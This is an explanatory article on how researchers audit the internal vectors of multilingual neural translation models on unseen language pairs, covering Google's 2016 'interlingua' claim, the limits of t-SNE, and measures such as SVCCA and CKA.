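# Auditing the internal representations of neural translation models on unseen language pairs

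## What happens inside a translation model that meets an unseen language pair?

A multilingual neural translation model is a single neural network that translates among many languages. It learns from sentences paired with their translations, but its training data rarely covers every combination of languages. A model may have trained on translations from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish, but never on Portuguese sentences paired with Spanish ones. Portuguese–Spanish is then an unseen, or zero-shot, pair. The model can often translate between the two languages anyway, though the quality varies.

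The model connects the two languages through a series of representations, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that the network computes for a text at each layer. Nobody designed these vectors, and looking at them doesn't reveal what they encode. Auditing them therefore means testing them indirectly, for instance by checking whether a Portuguese sentence and its Spanish translation produce similar numbers, or whether a language's word order is detectable in the vectors.

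### One sentence, from Portuguese to Spanish

*No Language Left Behind* (2022) introduced NLLB-200, Meta's 200-language translator. Before the network processes a sentence, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 256,000 shared by all the languages. In the Portuguese sentence "O polvo dorme" ("the octopus sleeps"), "polvo" means octopus, but in Spanish it means dust. Assuming "polvo" is a single token, the network starts from the same vector for both meanings and can distinguish them only by the surrounding tokens.

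The surroundings come in through the encoder, the part of the translator that turns the source sentence into vectors. In the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, according to *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), the encoder is a stack of twelve layers. Each layer performs two operations:

$Z = X + \text{self-attention}(\text{norm}(X))$

$Y = Z + \text{feed-forward}(\text{norm}(Z))$

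Here $X$ holds one vector per token, and "norm" rescales the vectors to keep training stable. Self-attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, in proportions that the network computes for each sentence. The feed-forward step then works on each vector separately. The "$X\,+$" means that a layer adds to a vector rather than replacing it. After twelve rounds, the vector at "polvo" also reflects "O" and "dorme". It reflects Portuguese too, because a language tag precedes the sentence. This tag is a special token that identifies the source or target language.

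The decoder, which writes the translation from these vectors, has twelve layers as well, and each has one extra operation. This is cross-attention, which takes a weighted mix of the encoder's vectors at every step of the writing. Suppose the decoder has produced "El". It computes a probability for each of the 256,000 tokens as the next one, and if all goes well "pulpo" comes out on top. The program appends that token and runs the decoder again, until a token for the end of the sentence comes up. In the notation of *No Language Left Behind*, with source tokens $W$, encoder output $H$, source language $\ell_s$, target language $\ell_t$ and output tokens $v$:

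$H = \text{encoder}(W, \ell_s), \qquad v_{i+1} = \text{decoder}(H, \ell_t, v_1, \ldots, v_i)$

*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* warns against averaging cross-attention weights, which researchers have often used to match each target word to the source word that produced it. Some tokens that occur in every sentence receive inflated weights, which dominate the average.

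Training adjusts the network's parameters with the sole objective of making the human translation more probable. This objective does not directly constrain what $H$ looks like, or whether text about octopuses is represented in the same place in Portuguese and Spanish.

### Unseen pairs, unseen languages and the detour through English

*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the first system to translate unseen pairs with a single shared network and no additional steps. The system predates the layers described above. It used LSTMs, networks that process a sentence token by token, with an attention module between encoder and decoder and a shared list of usually 32,000 word pieces. To make it multilingual, the team changed only the data, putting a tag for the target language in front of each source sentence but no tag for the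 source language.

Johnson and colleagues state that their method works between languages the model has already seen in training, one as a source and the other as a target, but not for entirely new languages. An unseen language is much harder to translate because no training example connects its words to those of another language. Unseen pairs, by contrast, are normal in large translation models. NLLB-200 covers 202 language varieties, which make more than 20,000 pairs, but its developers mined parallel sentences from the web for only 1,465 pairs without English.

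The established way around missing data is pivot translation, which means translating into a third language, usually English, and then into the target. This takes two runs instead of one. The second run cannot recover information lost in the first, and translating into English loses quite a lot. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Omnilingual MT* that "you" marks neither gender nor number. The Portuguese sentence "Vocês estão cansadas" addresses several women. Its English translation, "You are tired", could also address one man, so a translator working from the English alone into Spanish must guess the gender and number.

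Direct translation of an unseen pair runs the network once, without producing an English sentence along the way. Johnson and colleagues called this "implicit bridging". The name suggests that something English-like, or at least common to the languages, connects them inside the network, but translation scores alone cannot establish that.

### The scores of 2016

The scores in question are BLEU scores. BLEU compares a machine translation with a human reference translation by counting shared sequences of one, two, three and four words. If $p_n$ is the share of the machine's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then

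$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$

where $B$ is a penalty for output that is shorter than the reference. Researchers compute it over a whole test set and usually multiply by 100. It is a crude measure. Against the reference "El pulpo duerme", the perfectly good "El pulpo está durmiendo" matches on two words of four and on one two-word sequence of three, and on nothing longer. BLEU also depends on how one splits text into words, which is awkward for Chinese or Thai, and it gives no credit for the right word with a different ending. So a BLEU score in Spanish and one in Japanese are not on the same scale. What one can compare is two systems on the same test.

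| Direction and method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Portuguese→Spanish, unseen, model trained on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish | 21.62 |
| Portuguese→Spanish, unseen, model trained on both pairs in both directions | 24.75 |
| Portuguese→Spanish through English, older phrase-based system | 28.99 |
| Portuguese→Spanish through English, neural | 30.91 |
| Portuguese→Spanish, neural, trained directly on the pair | 31.50 |
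| Spanish→Japanese, unseen, model trained on twelve directions | 9.14 |
| Spanish→Japanese through English, same model | 18.00 |

The models could translate directly between language pairs they had not seen in training, which surprised people, but translating through English scored higher every time. The better of the two Portuguese–Spanish models reached about 80% of the score for translating through English. For Spanish and Japanese, which are unrelated, the figure was about half.

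In the first two rows, the second model scored three points higher than the first, which is odd because its extra training was from Spanish and into Portuguese, the reverse of what the test required. Johnson and colleagues believed the model could improve this way only because it had learned "a form of interlingua", and they published pictures of its vectors to support this.

After a little further training on real Portuguese–Spanish sentences, about a tenth as many as the directly trained system had used, the second model scored 31.77, slightly above that system. Similarly, Ukrainian→Russian scored 16.73 unseen and 29.92 after a short extra run on direct examples, against 30.53 for a model that had such examples from the start. If so little extra training is enough, the network probably already contained most of what the translation needs but did not use it for the unseen pair.

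COMET, the main alternative to BLEU, is a neural model trained to score translations. Such metrics agree with human judges better than BLEU does, but they need training data, and NLLB-200 was evaluated without them because they extend poorly to languages with little text. They also become outdated. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that xCOMET, a descendant of COMET, no longer tracks human judgment well, and uses a large language model as the judge instead.

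### Where the target language enters

Google's 2016 model and NLLB-200 take in the target-language tag at different points, which matters a great deal to anyone inspecting them. In Google's model, the tag goes into the encoder, so the encoder's vectors for "O polvo dorme" can differ depending on whether the request is for Spanish or Japanese, and some of the translating may already happen in the encoder. In NLLB-200, the encoder gets the source tag and only the decoder gets the target tag, so the encoder's output for a given sentence is identical whatever the target language.

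Which placement is better for unseen pairs? The published answers conflict. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, trained encoder-decoder models with four placements on three collections of text, always with English on one side. On the trained pairs the placements differed by less than 0.3 BLEU. On the unseen pairs they differed like this:

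| Placement of tags | IWSLT17 | Europarl | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in encoder (as in Google's model) | 16.00 | 32.25 | 10.69 |
| Target in decoder | 10.44 | 30.73 | 3.11 |
| Source and target in encoder | 1.98 | 8.01 | 4.07 |
| Source in encoder, target in decoder (as in NLLB-200) | 7.67 | 29.81 | 1.91 |

Off-target translation, which is output in a language other than the one requested, accounts for much of the loss in the low scores. Google's placement, with the target tag in the encoder, scores best throughout the table. But *No Language Left Behind* reports that this placement hurts performance on unseen pairs, and gives that as the reason for choosing a different one. *Language Tokens* (2022) got its best results with both tags in the encoder and the target tag repeated in the decoder, which adds just one token to the lowest-scoring setup in the table. *LCS* (2024), which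 proposes a different way of feeding tags to the encoder, agrees with *No Language Left Behind*.

*Efficient Inference for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021) offers a mechanism that may reconcile some of these results. If every training example has English on one side, every non-English input has an English target. An encoder without a target tag can therefore detect the input language and start translating towards English, leaving the decoder with vectors it cannot turn into Spanish. A source tag would make the input language trivial to detect. The final NLLB-200 had thousands of training directions without English, so a Portuguese input no longer implied an English output and the shortcut no longer worked. The amount of data probably matters too. On Europarl, which has about two million sentence pairs per direction compared with fewer than 200,000 in the other collections,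 three of the four placements score within 2.5 points of each other. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits the results better than the idea that one placement is always right.

According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *NLLB*, the software library many people use to run the model, the default input format changed in April 2023 to put the source language before the sentence. A switch restores the old format, but the documentation describes that format in two ways. One note puts the target language at the front, while the reference entry puts the source language at the end. Anyone who extracts encoder vectors from this model should print the token numbers to check which format the input uses.

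### The interlingua that people designed

In machine translation, an interlingua is a representation of meaning that is the same whatever the source or target language. Builders of interlingual systems wrote one set of rules to analyse each language into this representation and another to generate each language from it. This approach was attractive because twenty languages need only 20 analysers and 20 generators, rather than a separate system for each of the 380 translation directions. One such project, Distributed Language Translation, ran in Utrecht from 1985 to 1990 and used a modified Esperanto as the interlingua for twelve European languages. An interlingua had to express every distinction that any of the languages might require, and nobody managed to define one that did so outside narrow subjects. But a linguist could read the entry for a word in a hand-designed interlingua and object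 to it, which isn't possible with a neural model's internal representations.

### Translation models in 2026

Meta's Omnilingual MT, from March 2026, supports more than 1,600 languages and now has the widest benchmarked coverage of any translator. Alastruey and colleagues built two versions, both based on the language model Llama 3.

OMT-NLLB is an encoder-decoder with 3 billion parameters that translates from 1,600 languages into 250. Its encoder comes from OmniSONAR, a model that compresses a whole sentence into one vector and places translations of each other at nearly the same point. This is about as close to an engineered interlingua as current practice gets. Meta's team first froze the encoder and trained the decoder, partly on translations and partly on reproducing sentences in their own language. For the 114 languages with a substantial amount of text for the reproduction task, that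 task raised scores by an average of 5.2 points on chrF++, a relative of BLEU that also counts matching characters. A language can therefore be included in this stage without any translations, a case that the definition of an unseen pair does not cover. The team then removed the single-vector bottleneck and let the decoder attend to every token, as in the octopus example. This broke the alignment between languages, so the remaining training used only translations. The finished model scored 3.4 chrF++ points higher than OmniSONAR on FLoRes+, a standard test set. On Bible verses, chrF++ rose and xCOMET fell slightly.

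OMT-LLaMA is a decoder-only model with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. A single stack of layers processes the instruction and the source sentence, then generates the translation, with no encoder or cross-attention. The prompt names the languages in words, such as "Spanish" or "Twi (Akuapem dialect)", instead of using language tags. The position of these names still matters because each token attends only to earlier ones. The template for the first phase of translation training puts the source sentence before the language names, so the vectors at the source words cannot depend on the target language. They can depend on it if the prompt names the target language first.

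The models' translation performance is "non-trivial" from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200. By the team's own standard, the models understand a little over 400 languages sufficiently well. Many of the ordinary language models that the team tested could interpret a rare language but produced text that hardly resembled it.

General-purpose language models also translate, and for well-resourced languages they are among the best systems available. In the annual comparison that Nagata, Perrella and colleagues (2025) ran at the Conference on Machine Translation, the organisers themselves added 24 of the 60 systems, all of them language models or online translation services. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes entries in all 23 directions, using language models that write several candidate translations and choose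 among them by pairwise voting. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) places GPT 5.5, whose vectors OpenAI does not let outsiders see, consistently near the top of that year's field, though by its own automatic metric and without human scores to check against.

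## Did Google's 2016 model create a common language of its own?

Google's 2016 model did not create a language in any ordinary sense. Johnson and colleagues looked inside several of their networks and found that translations of the same sentence often produced similar vectors, regardless of language. In at least one network, though, this was only partly true. The story that Google's translator had invented a language was based only on the first result.

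### 74 sentences in three languages

The best-known picture comes from a model trained on English–Japanese and English–Korean in both directions, so Japanese–Korean was an unseen pair. The team searched a database and found 74 English sentences that had both a Japanese and a Korean translation. The model then translated each sentence in these triples into the other two languages, producing six translations per triple and 444 in total, a third of them between Japanese and Korean.

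At every step of the writing, the team recorded the context vector, which is the mix of encoder vectors that the decoder receives at that step. If the encoder has produced vectors $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ for the source sentence, and the attention module assigns them the weights $a_{t,1}, \ldots, a_{t,n}$ at step $t$, then

$c_t = a_{t,1} h_1 + a_{t,2} h_2 + \cdots + a_{t,n} h_n$

The 444 translations took 9,978 steps, each of which produced a context vector of 1,024 numbers. The team used t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data, to reduce each vector to a point in three dimensions. They gave all points from the same triple the same colour and joined the points of each translation with a line.

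The points formed distinct clumps, each of a single colour. One clump consisted of translations of "The stratosphere extends from about 10km to about 50km in altitude." When the team recoloured this clump by source language, all three languages appeared.

The recolouring matters because some of the closeness is trivial. English→Japanese and English→Korean translations of a sentence start from the same English words, and their context vectors are mixtures of encoder vectors for those words. Finding vectors computed from English, Japanese and Korean input in the same clump is more informative.

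Even so, the stratosphere sentence is an awkward example. Johnson and colleagues note that Japanese and Korean share many word pieces, because numbers, names and dates are often written with the same characters. "10km" and "50km" may well have looked identical in all three versions, and identical tokens enter the network as identical vectors. The test was also fairly easy. To end up in the right clump, a vector only had to be closer to other translations of its own sentence than to those of 73 other sentences.

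### What t-SNE preserves

t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. It tries to keep each point's close neighbours close, and it doesn't try to preserve distances in general. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure. For every pair of data points $x_i$ and $x_j$, the program first computes how strongly $j$ counts as a neighbour of $i$:

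$P_{j|i} = \dfrac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user chooses a setting called perplexity, which is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has, and the program adjusts every $\sigma_i$ to match. It then averages $P_{i|j}$ and $P_{j|i}$ and divides by the number of points, $n$, to get $P_{ij} = (P_{i|j} + P_{j|i})/2n$.

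The points $y_i$ in the picture get neighbour strengths too, by a different formula:

$Q_{ij} = \dfrac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$

Finally, the program moves the points to minimize the mismatch $\sum P_{ij} \log (P_{ij}/Q_{ij})$. Plotting two close neighbours far apart adds a lot to this sum, but plotting two distant points close together adds little.

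Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) had demonstrated these side effects on artificial data by October 2016, in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, and Wattenberg and Viégas also co-wrote the translation paper. (This Johnson is Ian, not Melvin.) Because $\sigma_i$ adapts to local density, a cluster ten times as spread out as another appeared about the same size. In another test, they used three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this spacing correctly at perplexity 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the settings they tried showed the spacing correctly. Random noise formed convincing clumps at perplexity 2. The review *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers still commonly interpret distances between clusters in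 plots that do not preserve them.

Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE plot cannot reveal how strongly the data cluster, which is more damaging for the Google picture. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies each exponential in the formula for $P_{j|i}$ by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, leaving the neighbour strengths and the picture unchanged.

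For example, suppose the squared distance is 1 between two translations of a sentence and 4 between unrelated sentences, so unrelated sentences are twice as far apart as translations. Adding 100 to both squared distances gives 101 and 104, or distances of about 10.05 and 10.20, so unrelated sentences are only 1.5% farther apart. t-SNE would draw the same clumps in both cases. Constructing the second case exactly can take almost as many dimensions as there are points, and Google had 1,024 dimensions for 9,978 points, so the most extreme versions may not be possible there. But readers still can't tell from the picture how much farther apart unrelated sentences were than translations.

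The absence of clumps is not reliable evidence either. When Bergam and colleagues added a single point in the middle of 400 points that formed two clear clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the clusters disappeared from the plot.

The single-colour clumps in the picture do show that a vector's nearest neighbours mostly belonged to translations of the same sentence. The t-SNE program never receives the colours, so clumps produced by noise would have come out in mixed colours. One has to measure distances in the original 1,024 dimensions to find out how much nearer these neighbours were than vectors from other sentences.

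Johnson and colleagues do not report the perplexity or how many runs they made. Repeating the run would have been a useful but insufficient check. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) tested UMAP, a related method, on a random cloud of points. The median of 1,000 runs looked almost identical to a single run, including dense and sparse patches that were only noise. They suggest adding a little noise to the data before each run, and found that 1% to 5% noise reduced such false patterns with little harm to the rest of the picture.

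### The Portuguese–Spanish picture

The second picture comes from the weaker of the two Portuguese–Spanish models, which had trained only on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish. The team ran 153 triples through it in three directions, producing 459 translations. This time many of the Portuguese→Spanish translations formed a large region separate from the two trained directions, while others fell among the trained ones. So for many sentences, the model's vectors on the unseen pair differed from those it computed for the same meaning on a trained pair.

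Johnson and colleagues write that only further investigation could settle whether the separate region means anything, but translations in it tended to have lower BLEU scores. They also don't establish why this model looked different from the Japanese–Korean one. One possible reason is that the Japanese–Korean model was trained in both directions, whereas this one was never trained with Spanish as input or Portuguese as output.

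To check the link with quality, the team needed a distance between whole translations, and two translations rarely have the same number of word pieces. They solved this by treating each translation as a curve through the 1,024-dimensional space. A translation with vectors $y_0, \ldots, y_{n-1}$ becomes a curve $\gamma$ that starts at $y_0$, ends at $y_{n-1}$ and passes through the others at equal intervals, with straight lines in between:

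$\gamma\left(\dfrac{i}{n-1}\right) = y_i$

The distance between two translations is the average gap between their curves at $m$ evenly spaced positions, where $m$ is the length of the longer one and $d$ is the distance between two points:

$\text{dissimilarity}(\gamma_1, \gamma_2) = \dfrac{1}{m} \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} d\left(\gamma_1\left(\tfrac{i}{m-1}\right), \gamma_2\left(\tfrac{i}{m-1}\right)\right)$

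If one translation has three word pieces and the other has five, the method compares them at the start, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along, and at the end. The shorter translation has no vector at the quarter point, so the method uses the midpoint between its first and second vectors. This is simple, but it matches vectors by relative position, so two translations that express the same things in a different order will look farther apart than they should.

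The team measured how far the vectors of each unseen-pair translation lay from those of a translation of the same sentence in a trained direction. The correlation between this distance and the BLEU score was −0.42, so translations that lay farther away tended to be worse. This correlation is better evidence than the t-SNE picture because it was calculated from the original vectors.

The correlation is still moderate. Its square shows that distance accounts for about 18% of the variation in scores. Some of the rest is probably noise in BLEU, which is especially crude for single sentences. The earlier example "El pulpo está durmiendo", for instance, would score zero. The correlation also doesn't show that distance causes bad translations, because a long or unusual sentence could produce both odd vectors and a poor translation.

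### Blending two target tags

Inside the network the target-language tag is a vector too, so it is possible to mix two of them. Instead of a single tag, Johnson and colleagues fed in a weighted average such as

$(1 - w) \cdot \text{Spanish tag} + w \cdot \text{Portuguese tag}$

and varied $w$ from 0 to 1. One might expect the middle values to give a language halfway between Spanish and Portuguese. Mostly the output just switched from one language to the other, and no new language appeared in between. In one example, about a guinea pig, the model called the animal "cobaia" at weights of 0.80 and 1.00, and "porquinho-da-índia" at a lower weight. Both are ordinary Portuguese words.

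We can infer little from this result about whether the encoder's vectors are shared between languages. The decoder learned from real sentences, each in one language, so it would probably produce one language even if everything before it were language-neutral.

Blending languages can work when a real intermediate language exists. *Continuous multilinguality with language vectors* (2016) describes a language model, which predicts text rather than translating it, with an adjustable vector for each language. The model predicted the King James Bible of 1611 best when the vector was about midway between Middle English and Modern English. The model stayed almost perfectly tuned to English for about the first third of the way from English to German, but its predictions of English became drastically worse as the vector approached German.

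### How an interlingua became a secret language

Google's researchers made this claim with varying confidence. In the abstract of their 2016 paper, Johnson and colleagues wrote that their analyses hint at "a universal interlingua representation", and they kept the hedge in the 2017 journal version. The 2016 paper's conclusion is firmer, saying that the visual analysis "shows that these models learn a form of interlingua representation". In the Google blog post *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Schuster, Johnson and Thorat (2016) called the clumps "a sign of existence of an interlingua in the network". They showed the Japanese–Korean picture and left out the Portuguese–Spanish one.

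Some early coverage was careful. On 17 November 2016, The Register's *Google's neural network learns to translate languages it hasn't been trained on* quoted only the phrase "some sort of shared representation". Later that month, HotHardware's *Don't Freak But Google Researchers Discovered...* reported that Google's AI had created "its own secret language". In February 2017, the World Economic Forum's *Google's AI translation tool seems to have invented its own language* quoted Google's statement about an interlingua correctly, but explained the interlingua as a language the machine had constructed for itself. By 2019, the translation blog *Machine Translation Weekly 7* had revisited the "created its own language" stories and explained the research behind them in terms of a shared representation.

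The word "interlingua" probably encouraged the mistake, since a hand-designed interlingua could be a language. To count as one, Google's vectors should have at least a vocabulary of recurring units with stable meanings and a grammar for combining them. The team reported neither, and their pictures could not have revealed them, because the closeness of vectors does not show what the parts of a vector stand for.

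A sentence's representation in a common language would be the same whatever the target language, but the model's context vectors also fail this test. The decoder uses one context vector for each word piece it writes, so the same English sentence yields one sequence of vectors when translated into Japanese and another, often of a different length, when translated into Korean.

Researchers who later wanted word-like units inside a translation model had to build them in. *Learning an Artificial Language for Knowledge-Sharing in Multilingual Translation* (2022) describes a model trained to map its encoder's vectors to a finite set of codes, partly to make its internal representations easier to interpret.

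## How can the representations of different languages be compared?

Researchers usually start with multi-way parallel data, the same sentences translated into many languages. They run each language's version through the model and record the vectors at one layer. A sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens, so they average the token vectors of each sentence into a single vector. Then they compare the averages for two languages.

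Representing $n$ sentences as vectors of $d$ numbers in each language produces two tables, $X$ for language A and $Y$ for language B, each with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Matching rows represent the same sentence. Studies differ in how they reduce the two tables to a single score, and the choice of method can reverse the conclusion.

### Cosine similarity and retrieval

The simplest score compares one row of $X$ with the matching row of $Y$:

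$\cos(x, y) = \dfrac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths make no difference. A high cosine can be misleading, though, because a few very large coordinates can dominate it. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998 despite having opposite second coordinates. If every sentence's vector has a first coordinate near 100, unrelated sentences look as similar as translations.

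Translation retrieval avoids this problem by using ranks. For each sentence in language A, a program finds the sentence in language B whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. The retrieval accuracy is the share of these nearest neighbours that are correct translations. Accuracies from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable, because guessing would be right 0.01% of the time among 10,000 candidates but more than 1% of the time among the 74 sentences of Google's Japanese–Korean picture.

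### SVCCA and CKA

Two other measures compare the whole tables at once. Both start by subtracting each column's average, which removes any constant offset between the languages.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) then takes three steps, given here in the notation of *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026). The first is a singular value decomposition, $X = U_X S_X V_X^\top$, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the vectors vary along them. SVCCA keeps the top $p_x$ directions, usually enough to cover 99% of the variance, and drops the rest as noise. The result is a narrower table, $X' = X V_X^{(p_x)}$. The same procedure turns $Y$ into $Y'$.

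The second step looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X'$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y'$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the sentences. Their correlation is $\rho_1$. The next pair of sums must be uncorrelated with the first pair and gives $\rho_2$, and so on until the narrower table runs out of directions. The last step averages the correlations:

$\text{SVCCA}(X, Y) = \dfrac{1}{r} \sum_{q=1}^{r} \rho_q, \qquad r = \min(p_x, p_y)$

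CKA, or centred kernel alignment, compares sentences within each language first. The table $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of sentences in language A, and $YY^\top$ does the same for language B. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write it in an equivalent form that is quicker to compute:

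$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \dfrac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

### A language turned by 90 degrees

Suppose two models each represent a sentence as a vector of two numbers, and the vectors of four sentences average to zero. In the first model, language B's vectors are language A's rotated by 90 degrees. In the second, they are language A's with the second coordinate multiplied by four.

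| Sentence | Language A | B, turned | B, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −4) |

In the turned case, every translation pair has a cosine of 0. For CKA, the entries of $Y^\top X$ are 0, −2, 8 and 0, whose squares sum to 68. Both $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ have the entries 8 and 2 on the diagonal, in opposite order, so each has norm $\sqrt{68}$. CKA is therefore 68/68 = 1. The same calculation for the stretched case gives 128/272, or about 0.47.

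| | Cosine of each pair | Retrieval accuracy | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, turned | 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| B, stretched | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.47 |

CKA stays the same if one rotates a language's vectors or multiplies them all by the same number. SVCCA also stays the same if one skews the vectors or stretches them in one direction, as long as this doesn't change which directions SVCCA keeps in its first step. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should change with such stretching, because the directions in which the vectors vary most tend to carry information that is useful and consistent across networks.

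Rotating the vectors can greatly change a decoder's output, because its weights are fixed. In the rotated case, language B's vector for sentence 1 points the same way as language A's vector for sentence 2, so a decoder that had learned to translate from A would probably translate it as sentence 2. A high SVCCA or CKA score shows at most that some linear conversion between the two languages' vectors would work well. The model may not contain that conversion, so a high score doesn't show that a decoder could use one language's vectors in place of the other's.

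### What averaging over tokens hides

Suppose a two-token sentence has the vectors (1, 3) and (3, 1), while both tokens of its translation have the vector (2, 2). Both averages are (2, 2), so the sentences are identical under every measure above. But cross-attention gives the decoder access to individual tokens, so the decoder can pick out the first word in the original sentence but not in the translation.

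Averaging also dilutes differences. If two thirty-token sentences differ in one word, that word's own vector makes up a thirtieth of the average. Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) point out in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* that averaging amounts to assuming each token is equally likely to correspond to every token of the translation. They averaged anyway because matching tokens across more than a hundred languages was infeasible.

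### How reliable are the scores?

The scores can be high even for noise if there are too few sentences. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map is useless when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are sentences, because such a map can then turn any set of vectors into any other. SVCCA avoids this problem only to the extent that it drops directions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that ordinary CKA also gives high scores to random data when dimensions outnumber samples, and describes a corrected version. For tables of independent random numbers with $n$ sentences and $d$ dimensions, linear CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 dimensions, that is 0.91 for 100 sentences and 0.25 for 3,000. A simple safeguard is to shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that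 the sentences no longer match, and report the resulting score.

CKA owes some of its reputation to a test on image classifiers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a network from different random starting points, then checked whether each measure could match a layer in one copy to the same layer in another. CKA was right 99.3% of the time and SVCCA 9.9%, which is about chance. But the gap mostly disappeared when they repeated the test on English–German translation encoders. CKA was right 74% to 96% of the time and SVCCA 76% to 90%, depending on where in the layer they took the vectors. The image result is therefore a poor reason to dismiss SVCCA studies of translation models.

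Matching layers between networks is also a different task from comparing languages within one network. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, tested the second task on language models that fill in missing words rather than translate. They trained three versions that differed only in where they rescaled the vectors, using English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian text. They then trained each version to classify English sentence pairs and tested it on French and Bulgarian. All three did about equally well, with 72% accuracy on French.

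In two of the models, CKA between languages was fairly high at every layer. In the third, it fell to almost zero from the middle layer on, and a second training run gave the same result. In those layers, retrieval still found the correct French translation among 10,000 candidates more than half the time, and SVCCA was between about 0.5 and 0.8. So a CKA near zero doesn't show that a model's representations of two languages are unrelated.

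*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that measures based on neighbours can disagree with CKA. Two representations can rank all distances between sentences identically, so that every sentence has the same neighbours in both, and still fail a CKA test, because CKA also depends on how large the distances are. The measures often agree, however. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) found correlations above 0.9 between CKA and success at aligning sentences, for four language pairs.

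Del and Fishel propose a simpler score, average neuron-wise correlation. It correlates each column of $X$ with the same column of $Y$ and averages the absolute values:

$\text{ANC}(X, Y) = \dfrac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} |\text{corr}(X_i, Y_i)|$

This measure gives 0 for the turned language and 1 for the stretched one, so it is closer to what a decoder needs. It also detected the similarity that CKA missed in the third model. But taking the absolute value is questionable. Del and Fishel justify it by noting that a later layer can reverse a sign with a negative weight. However, the same weights process every language, so a layer cannot easily reverse the sign for French alone.

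Even the method of computing one vector per sentence can change the result. Researchers disagreed over whether languages converge or diverge in the deeper layers of multilingual BERT, another model that fills in missing words. Del and Fishel's earlier *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs* (2021) traced the conflict to two choices by the team that found divergence. That team had used the vector of one special token instead of averaging the token vectors, and had compared languages with PWCCA, a relative of SVCCA that weights the correlations.

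Taking the highest score from many pairs of layers adds another bias. It inflates the result because some pairs will score well by chance, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Researchers also still don't agree on which measure is best. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) reports that its own neuron-based score tracks large language models' multilingual benchmark results better than the alternatives it tested, including CKA, SVCCA and ANC.

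### 103 languages in one translator

Kudugunta and colleagues at Google ran the first large study of this kind. Their encoder-decoder had 375 million parameters and was trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs, covering 102 languages to and from English. Each language pair had between about ten thousand and a billion sentences. They compared the languages on nearly 3,000 sentences available in all 103 languages, averaging the representations over tokens and computing SVCCA between languages at each layer.

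The encoder's representations clustered by language family, and often by branch within a family. Turkish and Azeri formed one group, for example, and Uzbek, Kyrgyz and Kazakh another. Script visibly affected the input vectors, but its effect weakened higher up the encoder while family became more important. Most strikingly, Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours from the start and lay on top of each other by the last encoder layer, even though they shared no word pieces because the study's data had Serbian in Cyrillic and Croatian in Roman letters.

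Many linguists consider Serbian and Croatian to be forms of one language, so this is a good test of whether the model's representations depend on the alphabet. It is much less informative about languages with different grammar. The team also acknowledged that the clusters have several possible causes. Related languages tend to share vocabulary and script, and countries in the same political bloc may publish similar text on the web.

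Chance agreement also inflates the scores. For unrelated noise, the average squared correlation is roughly the number of directions kept divided by the number of sentences. If keeping 99% of the variance required 1,000 directions, the average would be about a third. Every language had the same sentences, so the inflation was probably similar across language pairs, and their ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

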